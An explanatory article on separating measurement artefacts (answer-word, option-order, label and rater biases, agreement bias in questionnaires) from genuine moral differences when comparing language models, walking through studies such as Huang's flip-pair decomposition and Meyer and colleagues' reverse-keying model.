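# Separating rater and model biases from genuine moral differences in language model evaluation

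## What a moral comparison of models measures and where bias enters

In a moral evaluation of a language model, researchers ask the model moral questions and score its answers. The questions may concern a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting someone, or a quarrel between flatmates. Researchers and developers use the scores to compare models, for instance to show that one breaks rules to prevent harm more readily than another. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of such evaluations by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, counted 69 papers between 2020 and 2025, with the number doubling roughly every 14 months.

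Two models can receive different scores without differing in moral judgement. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave self-driving-car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and reported that PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in particular departed from human preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on moral judgement tasks and rejected its conclusions because they found that the presentation of the options had confounded the results. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the answers, though the moral content stayed the same.

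### One dilemma, from scenario to ranking

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) contains a dilemma about a technical-support agent that has instructions to flag customers whose current plan does not match their needs. The agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly caller who earlier declined it because of the cost.

The evaluator first fixes the scenario, including details such as the price of an upgrade, which Libert and colleagues raised in five steps from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The evaluator then words the question. "Is it acceptable to recommend the upgrade?" and "Is it wrong to recommend the upgrade?" concern the same act, but a model that tends to say "yes" will look lenient under the first wording and severe under the second. The target model, the language model whose moral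 judgements are being evaluated, gives an answer, which may change from one run to the next. A rater, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model (called a judge model), turns the answer into a numerical score. After many dilemmas, the evaluator averages each target model's scores and compares the averages.

Averaging can even produce a ranking of values that appears in none of the individual results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six blocks of short scenarios and two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. When they averaged over the sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with violations of care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking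 matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

### The three usual formats

In a forced choice, the target model must pick from fixed options, such as "yes" and "no" or two courses of action. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes one such dataset, MoralChoice, which has 1,367 scenarios, in its overview of the field. Scoring is trivial because a program only has to read which option the model picked.

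In a questionnaire, the target model rates a series of statements or considerations on a scale, for example from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Many evaluators use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A common choice is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. The evaluator adds up the ratings to form a profile.

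The third format is the open-ended answer. The target model writes what the agent should do and why, and a rater scores the text, usually against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) is the best-known example, with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab.

Each format has its own source of error. Fixed options and scales leave the rater almost nothing to decide, but the answer words, the option order and the labels can affect the score. Free text removes the options, but the score then depends on someone's judgement of the prose. Results from one format also may not carry over to another. MINT Lab reports a study by Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 completed both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of concrete vignettes. The models' answers to the abstract questionnaire explained between 1%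 and 10% of the variance in their judgements of the vignettes, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are old now, but the warning about relying on a single format still applies.

### What goes into a score

A simple equation keeps the sources of a score apart:

observed score = stance + response-form effect + rater effect + noise

Stance is the position a target model takes on a moral question, apart from any effect of how the evaluator asked it. In the support-agent dilemma, it could be the rate at which the model would condemn the recommendation if the answer format had no influence. The response-form effect is the shift caused by the answer words, option order, labels or scale, such as a lean towards "yes". The rater effect is any change in the rating that comes from the rater rather than the quality or content of the answer. It includes general strictness, moral disagreement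 among raters, and self-preference, which is a judge model's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Noise is the variation between exact repeats of the same procedure.

The equation is a simplification. Effects can interact, so that a label influences one rater more than another. If an evaluator also varies accidental details in the scenario's wording, the equation needs a separate term for them.

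A study from outside ethics gives some idea of how much variance can come from unwanted sources. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) divided the variance in language models' ratings of people for depression among its sources. The choice of rating model accounted for 30.0%, the combination of rating model and format for another 15.8%, and the person being assessed for 10.5%. Moral scores may well divide differently, but the moral differences of interest may not be the largest source of variance there either.

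### Random error and systematic bias

Noise is random error that raises a score on some runs and lowers it on others, so averaging over more runs reduces it. Systematic bias shifts the score in the same direction every time, so more runs make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Libert and colleagues separated the effect of wording from chance variation. They gave each target model five paraphrases of the same dilemma and ran each version 100 times. If a model chooses an action at a true rate p, chance alone gives the observed rate over n runs a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With p at one half and 100 runs, that is 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The researchers measured the variance between paraphrases and subtracted this chance component to get the variance caused by wording. In the most extreme case, the rate of choosing an action differed by 99 percentage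 points between paraphrases. Running each version 10,000 times would cut the standard deviation due to chance from 5 points to half a point, but it would not reduce a gap that large.

Whether an error counts as random can depend on the study's design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt variants and repeated runs as random components, whose contribution to the error shrinks when the evaluator averages over more of them. It treats the scoring method and the temperature (a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's answers) as fixed choices, whose contribution shrinks only if the evaluator averages across different choices. A study with fifty phrasings can therefore treat the effect of prompt wording as random error, but in a study with one phrasing the effect is a bias that the evaluator can't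 detect from the data.

### Common and differential bias

In a comparison of models, the size of a bias matters less than whether it affects the models equally. Suppose models A and B each judge 100 acts, and a model's score is the number of acts it labels as wrong. Without error, A would score 60 and B 50.

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 60 | 50 | A stricter by 10 |
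| "Is this wrong?" adds 10 "yes" answers for both | 70 | 60 | A stricter by 10 |
| "Is this wrong?" adds 15 "yes" answers for B only | 60 | 65 | B stricter by 5 |

An error that moves all target models' scores equally is a common bias. It cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another, and it leaves the ranking unchanged. An error that moves some models' scores more than others is a differential bias, and here it reverses the ranking. Common bias still makes individual scores misleading, since A does not actually condemn 70 of the 100 acts. It can also become differential near the end of a scale. If A already condemned 95 acts, the same bias towards "yes" could add at most 5 to its score while adding 10 to B's.

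The same rater can produce either kind of bias. A strict rater who scores both models lowers both scores alike, but if the strict rater scores only A and a lenient one scores B, A is at a disadvantage. A crossed design avoids this by having every rater score every target model on every question form. It does not remove the bias of a rater who treats the models differently. In the depression study, 8.1% of the variance came from particular rating models scoring particular people above or below what their general level would predict, and using one rater for everybody does not remove that variance.

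*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) writes the distinction into a formula for judge models that pick the better of two answers. The probability that A beats B is

σ(θA − θB + γ + λA − λB)

where θ is each model's underlying ability, γ is the advantage of a position on the page, λ is the judge's affinity for each model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The judge's overall strictness does not appear, because it would lower both answers by the same amount. Affinity cancels only if it is equal for both. If A and B are equally good, position has no effect and the judge's affinity for A is 0.5 higher, A wins about 62% of the time.

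An average over many models can hide differential bias completely. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether models treat paired requests differently, calculates a signed shift for each model. The mean of those shifts captures only the bias that the models share, so a shift of +15 in one model and −15 in another averages to zero. The benchmark therefore also reports unsigned shifts, which ignore direction.

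A fair comparison has to meet a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instake* (2025) uses Meredith's definition, under which respondents with the same underlying trait have the same distribution of observed scores, whichever group they belong to. That paper compares models with people. For two target models, the condition means that equal stances should yield equal scores, apart from noise.

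### No answer key

An evaluator can check a rater's grading of arithmetic against the correct answers. If a judge model accepts 54 as the product of 7 and 8, it has made a mistake, and counting such mistakes for each target model shows whether the judge treats the models alike. The support-agent dilemma has no single correct answer to check against, because Libert and colleagues wrote it so that both courses of action were defensible.

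The obvious substitute is to treat people's collective answer as correct. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed compared models with some reference standard, while only 10 asked whether a verdict fell within a reasonable range. They object that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Combining a group's judgements into one answer key also requires a rule. Different rules give different keys, and the combined judgements may contradict one another. Snoswell and colleagues accept that extreme cases have a correct answer. Such cases help identify very poor raters, but a rater can pass all of them and still favour one model where people disagree.

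Human raters also have biases. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with moral justifications they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. They identified the source correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and cues such as length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced their guesses. If all the target models sound equally artificial, the penalty is roughly the same for each. A model that sounds more human would be penalized less, giving it an advantage unrelated to ethics.

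Without an answer key, the evaluator has to detect bias by changing something that should not matter, holding the moral content fixed, and checking whether the score changes. Two versions of one question that differ in a single response factor form a flip pair. Suppose a model picks an option 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If order has an equal effect in both directions, the stance is 55% and the order effect is 15 points either way. Wasson and colleagues swapped the order in 30 combinations of model and scenario block. In 26 of them, the swap alone changed the ranking of values, or the pattern of contradictions where no ranking existed. A flip pair detects only the effect of the factor that the evaluator varied, so any error present in both versions remains in the estimate of stance.

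### Stance, consistency and reasoning

Researchers often use moral scores to answer three separate questions: which stance a model takes, how consistently it takes it, and how well it reasons. Nearly every paper in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues collected verdicts, but only 41% assessed consistency and 39% assessed the quality of reasoning. None tested whether a model's stated justification was the basis for its verdict.

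An evaluator can rank what a model considers worse only if the model's choices are free of cycles. If a model treats X as worse than Y, Y as worse than Z, and Z as worse than X, no ranking fits its choices. Wasson and colleagues tested for such cycles. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of 12 sets, 6 of them decisively, with at least nine-tenths of the probability on the favoured side of every pair. DeepSeek's choices fitted one in 9 sets, but never decisively. A table of verdicts would make the two models' rankings look equally firm. The researchers read each choice from the first token of the answer, with reasoning switched off, so models that deliberate first might do better or worse.

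Judging the reasoning requires a different kind of evidence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond the verdict to assess five abilities, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing when information is missing. Polished language is a poor guide to any of these abilities. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), answers from 13 models overwhelmingly used the vocabulary of the most advanced stages of a standard scale of moral development, regardless of model size, and some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. A rater who rewards mature-sounding prose would score nearly all of these models highly.

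The best-known argument about reasoning comes from a February 2026 *Nature* paper by the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Models are trained on a vast amount of text, including the standard test dilemmas and commentary on them, so an acceptable answer may come from weighing the considerations or from reproducing a familiar pattern. The answer alone is not enough to tell which, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

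Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases where weighing the moral considerations would lead to a different answer than reacting to associated words. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* describes a case in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This resembles incest on the surface, but the moral considerations are different, so a model that condemns it as incest is probably reacting to associated words. Haas and colleagues also want evaluators to vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, a model should judge a lie told to arrange a surprise party differently from an ordinary lie to a spouse, but its judgement shouldn't depend on which day the lie was told. They recommend running the same scenarios in several formats, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice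 and short open-ended form.

This argument concerns how well a model reasons, not which stance it takes. Consistency is some evidence of good reasoning, since a model that responds to the relevant considerations should not change its answer when only the format changes, but a perfectly consistent model could still be reproducing a pattern. Two models can differ sharply over the support agent whether or not either is competent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends studying outputs in moral contexts separately from the question of competence, partly because competence in a strong sense would require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. An evaluator who follows that advice can still compare stances, provided that the scores reflect the models' answers to the moral question and not the form of the question or the rater's habits.

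## Answer words, option order and labels in yes-or-no questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that a model's answer to a yes-or-no moral question often depended on the question's wording.

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 realistic dilemmas to language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good, and others cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. The second study, with 490 participants, tested whether phrasing changed the decision when the physical action stayed the same. Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so a model could reject an act under one phrasing and accept it under another. The human participants did not show this tendency. The preprint, *Large Language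 Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports results for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are all now old. According to PsyPost, the bias appeared across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

This bias is differential because GPT-4o is an exception, so a single phrasing could make GPT-4o appear to disagree with models that held the same view. The bias also distorts comparisons with people. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same wording, options and rating scale that earlier studies had given to people. They acknowledged that option order and labels could affect the models' answers, but kept the original format for the main analysis so that the comparison would be direct. However, Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that the same format may affect people and models differently.

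The source of the bias is uncertain. The paper suggests that companies may introduce or amplify it when they fine-tune models to behave as good chatbots, according to 404 Media. If so, the bias would probably vary with each developer's training methods.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie, and 687 clear ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. It asked each question in several forms and estimated how likely each model was to choose an action and how consistently it did so. Some models appeared uncertain even in the clear cases because their answers changed with the wording. This consistency measure shows that wording matters, but it doesn't identify which part of the wording changes the answers.

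### Three explanations for the same answer

Suppose a model is asked "Do you approve of recommending the upgrade?" and "Do you oppose recommending the upgrade?", each followed by an instruction to answer yes or no, and it answers "no" to both. The model may favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Or it may tend to reject whatever proposition the question contains, in which case it would still do so if the answer words or their order changed.

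All three tendencies produce the same pair of answers, so comparing "approve" with "oppose" can't separate them. They need different remedies, however. Varying the option order can deal with a preference for the last option, but not with a preference for the word "no".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed questions to measure the three tendencies separately. The study used 20 dilemmas about matters such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying, 19 of them taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma has two courses of action: a cost-benefit course, which breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and a rule course, which follows the rule. Only the question after the story changed between versions.

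### The graded ruler

Huang first estimated each model's stance without using yes-or-no answers. The model rated how acceptable the cost-benefit course was and, in a separate conversation, how acceptable the rule course was. Huang converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the rule rating from the cost-benefit rating to get the stance, θ (theta). If a model rates the cost-benefit course at 0.7 and the rule course at 0.4, θ is 0.3. θ ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when the two ratings are equal.

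Ratings have their own biases, so Huang averaged over 24 versions of the rating question. These covered both courses, two numerical scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and both directions of the scale. The model answered each version without seeing its other answers, so it could not use them to make its answers agree.

The versions did not agree perfectly. After Huang removed the variation due to chance, the typical spread between them was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model. The largest effect of question form on the yes-or-no answers was about 0.9, so the versions are a much steadier measure than the yes-or-no format they are used to check.

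### The flip pair

For the yes-or-no questions, Huang used flip pairs that differed by a single word, "approve" or "oppose". Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when "yes" is the answer that endorses it, as in the "approve" version. Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" is the endorsing answer, as in the "oppose" version. Two quantities follow:

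z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, estimates stance on a scale from −1 to 1. A tendency to answer "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so it tends to cancel in the sum. The second, b, estimates that tendency. A stance in favour of the course raises both probabilities, so it tends to cancel in the difference.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the course when "yes" endorses it (p₊) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
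| Endorses the course when "no" endorses it (p₋) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Stance (z) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pull towards "yes" (b) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Models A and B both endorse the course 55% of the time on average across the two forms of the question, but A has a stronger tendency to say "yes", which accounts for all of their apparent disagreement. An evaluator who asked only "Do you approve?" would find that A endorses the course 80% of the time and B 60%. An evaluator who asked only "Do you oppose?" would find B's endorsement rate 20 points higher than A's.

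### Separating word, position and verdict

The b in this example still combines the effects of the word, its position and the verdict. To isolate position, Huang asked every question with "yes" first and again with "no" first. If b changes when the order changes, position has an effect:

position pull = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2

word pull = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

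The word pull and the position pull add up to the value of b when "yes" comes first, which is what an ordinary flipped-question test measures. With reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a b of −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first. Half the difference gives a position pull of −0.21, towards the last option, and half the sum gives a word pull of −0.70, towards "no".

The apparent preference for the word "no" could still be a preference for the verdict it expresses, since "no" is always the rejecting answer to a yes-or-no question. Huang separated the two with neutral labels. One version of the question asks whether the model approves of the course of action and tells it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other versions swap the meanings of the letters, change "approve" to "oppose" or reverse the order of the options, alone or together, which gives eight combinations.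 The table ignores option order and shows how three models would answer if each had only one tendency.

| Question | Meaning of the letters | Favours the course | Prefers the letter A | Prefers to affirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Do you approve? | A = no, B = yes | B | A | B |
| Do you oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Do you oppose? | A = no, B = yes | A | A | B |

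Each tendency produces a different pattern of answers, so an evaluator can estimate all of them from the full set. Huang calls the last one verdict attachment, a preference for affirming or rejecting the proposition regardless of what it says or which label stands for the answer. A model with positive verdict attachment tends to agree both that it approves of a course of action and that it opposes it.

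### Visible and hidden bias

Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations, and collected 1.35 million answers. The main results use 18 of the 20 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

All the pulls below are on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive value means a pull towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

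| Configuration | Ordinary flip test | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

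Sonnet 4.5 had the largest visible bias in the study, and nearly all of it came from the word "no" and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary flip test, but with neutral labels it had the largest verdict attachment of any configuration (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). An evaluator who relied on the flip test would rank Sonnet 4.5 last for reliability and Luna near the top.

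It is unclear how Luna's verdict attachment stays hidden in the yes-or-no format, where "yes" is always the affirmative answer. If the pulls added together, Luna would need a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" to cancel the attachment. Yet when Huang used "I do" and "I do not" as labels, Luna leaned towards "I do" by 0.29. The pulls may therefore combine differently in different formats, so an evaluator can't safely measure one pull with neutral labels and subtract it from a yes-or-no score.

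The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are also based on incomplete data, because many of its answers did not follow the required format. The −0.91 is based on only 43% of the planned sets of matching questions, and the figure for verdict attachment on 11 dilemmas. A program could read 56% of the answers when "oppose" and "no" came first, compared with 98% when "oppose" and "yes" came first. The bias is large enough that its direction is hard to doubt, but its exact value is uncertain.

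Every configuration had at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero. With so many estimates, some intervals would exclude zero by chance, so Huang corrected for multiple tests and ignored effects of 0.05 or less. That left 20 of the 23 configurations with a detectable bias. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which pulls it had.

Even the direction of a model's order bias could depend on the answer format. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last option when the answers were "yes" and "no", but towards the first when they were "+" and "−". An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's order bias once and apply the same correction to every test.

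### Could "no" to both be a sensible answer?

A person with no firm view might reasonably deny both approving and opposing an act. If models do the same, their answers indicate neutrality rather than bias. Huang concedes that forced yes-or-no answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, but several results count against neutrality as the main explanation.

A neutral model should still deny both propositions when the answers are "A" and "B", which would give it a strongly negative verdict attachment. Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero. When models could describe their decision in their own words, they almost always chose one course. Huang also compared Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4-mini, both with reasoning off. Nearly all the dilemmas were close calls for both models, yet Sonnet 4.5's word pull was −0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini's was +0.01. If close calls alone led models to say "no" twice,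 GPT-5.4-mini should have done it too.

### A second way to flip the question

"Approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites to a language model, so Huang repeated the tests on three configurations with a different kind of flip. One question asked about the cost-benefit course and the other about the rule course, as in the study by Cheung and colleagues, so "yes" to the first and "no" to the second both favoured the cost-benefit course.

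Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13 with A/B labels, and the new interval included zero. It fell by similar amounts with "1" and "2" and with "+" and "−". Luna's word pull, which was almost zero in the first version, changed to −0.29. Its estimated stance changed little, from −0.16 to −0.11.

This weakens the claim that Luna has a general preference for affirming. Within the approve/oppose format, the effect appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang tested, at all three reasoning settings, but it seems to depend heavily on those two verbs. The biases of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 persisted after the change and became somewhat larger, at −0.96 and −0.94 in the ordinary flip test.

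Huang also paired original questions from the 2025 study with flipped versions and compared how often each model answered "no" to both with how often it answered "yes" to both. Double "no" answers exceeded double "yes" answers by 83 to 86 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, 48 to 58 for Haiku 4.5 and 14 to 33 for Luna, depending on the flipped version used. Some newer models therefore still show the bias that Cheung and colleagues found in older ones, though its size varies greatly.

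### The effect of reasoning

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and doing so reduced the largest visible biases. In the ordinary flip test, the bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Opus 5.

More reasoning did not reduce every kind of bias. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word pull stayed at about −0.15. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 with no reasoning to 0.32 at low effort and 0.22 at high effort, but its flip-test result hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at the flip test would miss the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini's flip-test bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 at low effort and was still 0.11 at high effort. The effort settings only roughly indicate how much reasoning took place, since models often did none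 at low effort.

Turning on reasoning can also change a model's stance, not just give a cleaner measurement of it. From no reasoning to high effort, the average θ rose by about 0.19 for both GPT-5.4-mini and Luna, towards the cost-benefit course.

### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A model's measured bias also depends on the dilemmas. If it strongly favours one course, it will choose that course under any phrasing, and b will be close to zero however susceptible the model is. Huang accounted for this by relating the answers to the stance from the graded ruler:

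p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

As before, σ is the logistic function. Susceptibility, m, is how far the question form shifts the model along the stance scale. The parameter s, which Huang calls decisiveness, controls how sharply the answers change near a tie. A model with a small s switches abruptly from rejecting to endorsing as its stance crosses zero, while a model with a large s gives mixed answers over a wide range of stances.

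Suppose a model has m and s both equal to 0.2. When its stance on a dilemma is 0, p₊ is 0.73 and p₋ is 0.27, so b is 0.46. When its stance is 0.9, both probabilities are above 0.97 and b is 0.03. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test of easy dilemmas would make it look almost unbiased.

Some of the near-zero results in the study may occur because few dilemmas were near the model's tie. Gemini 3 Flash had only three such dilemmas, so its small average bias is weak evidence of how it would behave in closer cases. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini had 17 of 18 dilemmas near its tie, so its estimated m of −0.03 for the answer word is fairly good evidence of low susceptibility to the word, although the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.09. The model still had a verdict attachment of 0.22.

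Under the same equations, averaging over question forms can give different z values to models with the same stance. Suppose two models have a stance of 0.5 and an s of 0.5. The first has no susceptibility, so it endorses the course 73% of the time in both forms, and its z is 0.46. The second has an m of 1, so it endorses the course 95% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, and its z is only 0.22.

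The bias doesn't cancel because probabilities can't exceed 1. The favourable form raises the second model's endorsement by 22 percentage points, while the unfavourable form lowers it by 46. Balancing the forms therefore makes a susceptible model look closer to neutral than it is. An m of 1 is larger than any in the study, but the effect remains noticeable at realistic values. Haiku 4.5's fitted values for the answer word are m = −0.42 and s = 0.375. With these values, a stance of 0.5 gives a z of 0.48, compared with 0.58 without the susceptibility.

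If the equations hold, balanced forms still place the model on the correct side of a tie and order its dilemmas correctly from least to most favourable. But comparing the size of z between models can mislead when their values of m or s differ. The fit also can't replace an independent measure of stance, because Huang needed the ruler's θ to estimate m and s.

Huang tested the equations by predicting Haiku 4.5's average bias on ten new dilemmas before decoding its yes-or-no answers. The predicted bias was −0.44 for the answer word and −0.37 for position, and the measured values were −0.49 and −0.32. Reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have given a worse prediction for the word but a better one for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The equations help explain why bias is largest near a tie, but they are not yet precise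 enough to correct a model's answer to a particular dilemma.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer format causes the bias, an evaluator can remove the format. Huang asked models to state in their own words which course they would take, without giving them options. A judge model then recorded whether each answer chose the cost-benefit course, chose the rule course or did not clearly commit to either.

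A judge that only records the model's decision has less room for bias than one that grades the decision or its justification. Huang used one judge from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. In each of the 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a decision and the other found that the model had not made one. Reversing the order of the judge's options did not turn any decision into its opposite.

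Huang also read 120 answers without seeing the judges' results. When Huang and the judge both saw a commitment, Huang agreed with the Claude judge on all 91 decisions and with the GPT judge on 82 of 83. They agreed less often on whether an answer contained a commitment at all, which lowered overall agreement to 88% with the Claude judge and 78% with the GPT judge. The sample deliberately overrepresented hard cases, so these figures understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. Huang is the study's only author, so a check by several independent readers would be more convincing.

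Free text only partly avoids the problem of models that refuse to take sides, since the prompt still demanded a single course of action. Both judges assigned the same clear decision to 97.5% of 23,035 answers. For each of the 21 configurations with free-text data, Huang correlated the decisions across dilemmas with the ruler's stances and with the balanced yes-or-no estimates. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases.

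These correlations are strong evidence that the three methods put a model's dilemmas in a similar order. They don't establish that the methods agree on how strongly a model favours one side, because adding the same amount to every estimate would leave a correlation unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash had an average stance of 0.55 on the ruler but 0.83 with balanced A/B questions. The logistic equations would predict this gap for a very decisive model, whose choices are more extreme than its ratings.

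### Comparing stances between models

The θ scale has a similar limitation. A θ of 0.3 may not represent the same strength of view in two models, because they may use rating scales differently. Huang therefore treats θ as meaningful within each model and does not assume that models share a unit. Evaluators can more safely compare which dilemmas each model favours more, or which side of a tie it falls on.

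The small number of dilemmas limits the conclusions further. More than a million answers give very precise estimates of how each model responds to these stories, but generalizing to other stories relies on a sample of at most 18. The dilemmas are also familiar and may have appeared in the models' training data. Huang varied the question but not the story, so the study can't show whether a model's stance would change with the details of the scenario.

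One disagreement in the data does look like a genuine moral difference. In the Rwanda dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the cost-benefit course, with a stance of 0.99, while the average for the other leading models was −0.67. Huang examined about 20 of its raw responses to the dilemmas with the largest disagreements. The model gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, so a preference for one end of the scale does not explain its answers. It also chose the sacrificial action in free text, and its explanations gave more weight to the consequences, while those of the other models gave more weight to the moral rule.

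## Agreement bias in moral questionnaires

A model can favour one end of a questionnaire's agreement scale regardless of the statements' content, just as it can favour "yes" or "no" when answering yes-or-no questions. Psychologists call a tendency to agree "acquiescence", and they studied it in people long before language models existed. If one target model tends to agree more than another, the two can receive different moral profiles even if their moral views are the same.

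The standard precaution is to word some items in the opposite direction. In a questionnaire measuring respect for authority, "An employee should follow a manager's instructions even when she disagrees with them" is forward-keyed, because agreement indicates more respect. "An employee may ignore instructions that she disagrees with" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less. A model whose answers reflect respect for authority should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a model biased towards agreement will tend to agree with both. Before averaging, the evaluator recodes the reverse-keyed items (on a five-point scale, 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2) so that a high score always means more respect for authority.

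### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe a rating with this equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale). The key, k, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The trait, θ, is what the evaluator wants to measure, which in a moral questionnaire would be the model's stance. The response bias, b, is positive if the model leans towards the upper end of the scale and negative if it leans towards the lower end, and ε is noise. The letters m, θ and b had other meanings in Huang's equations for yes-or-no questions.

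For a forward item, the equation reduces to x = θ + b + ε. For a reverse item, it becomes x = 2m − θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items shrinks the noise, so the forward mean F and the reverse mean R (before recoding) are approximately

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Two models on a five-point scale show why this matters.

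| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mean (F) | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Reverse mean before recoding (R) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Trait (θ) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Response bias (b) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score from reverse items alone, after recoding | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Both models have a trait score of 3.3, slightly above the midpoint. An evaluator who used only the forward items would conclude that A respects authority more than B by 0.8 points, while one who used only the reverse items would conclude that B respects it more by the same amount.

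Most questionnaires fall in between. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the equation gives an overall score of θ + (1 − 2p)b. With one item in five reversed, the false gap between A and B is still 0.48, and it disappears only when half the items are reversed. Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which trait and bias affect the response in opposite directions.

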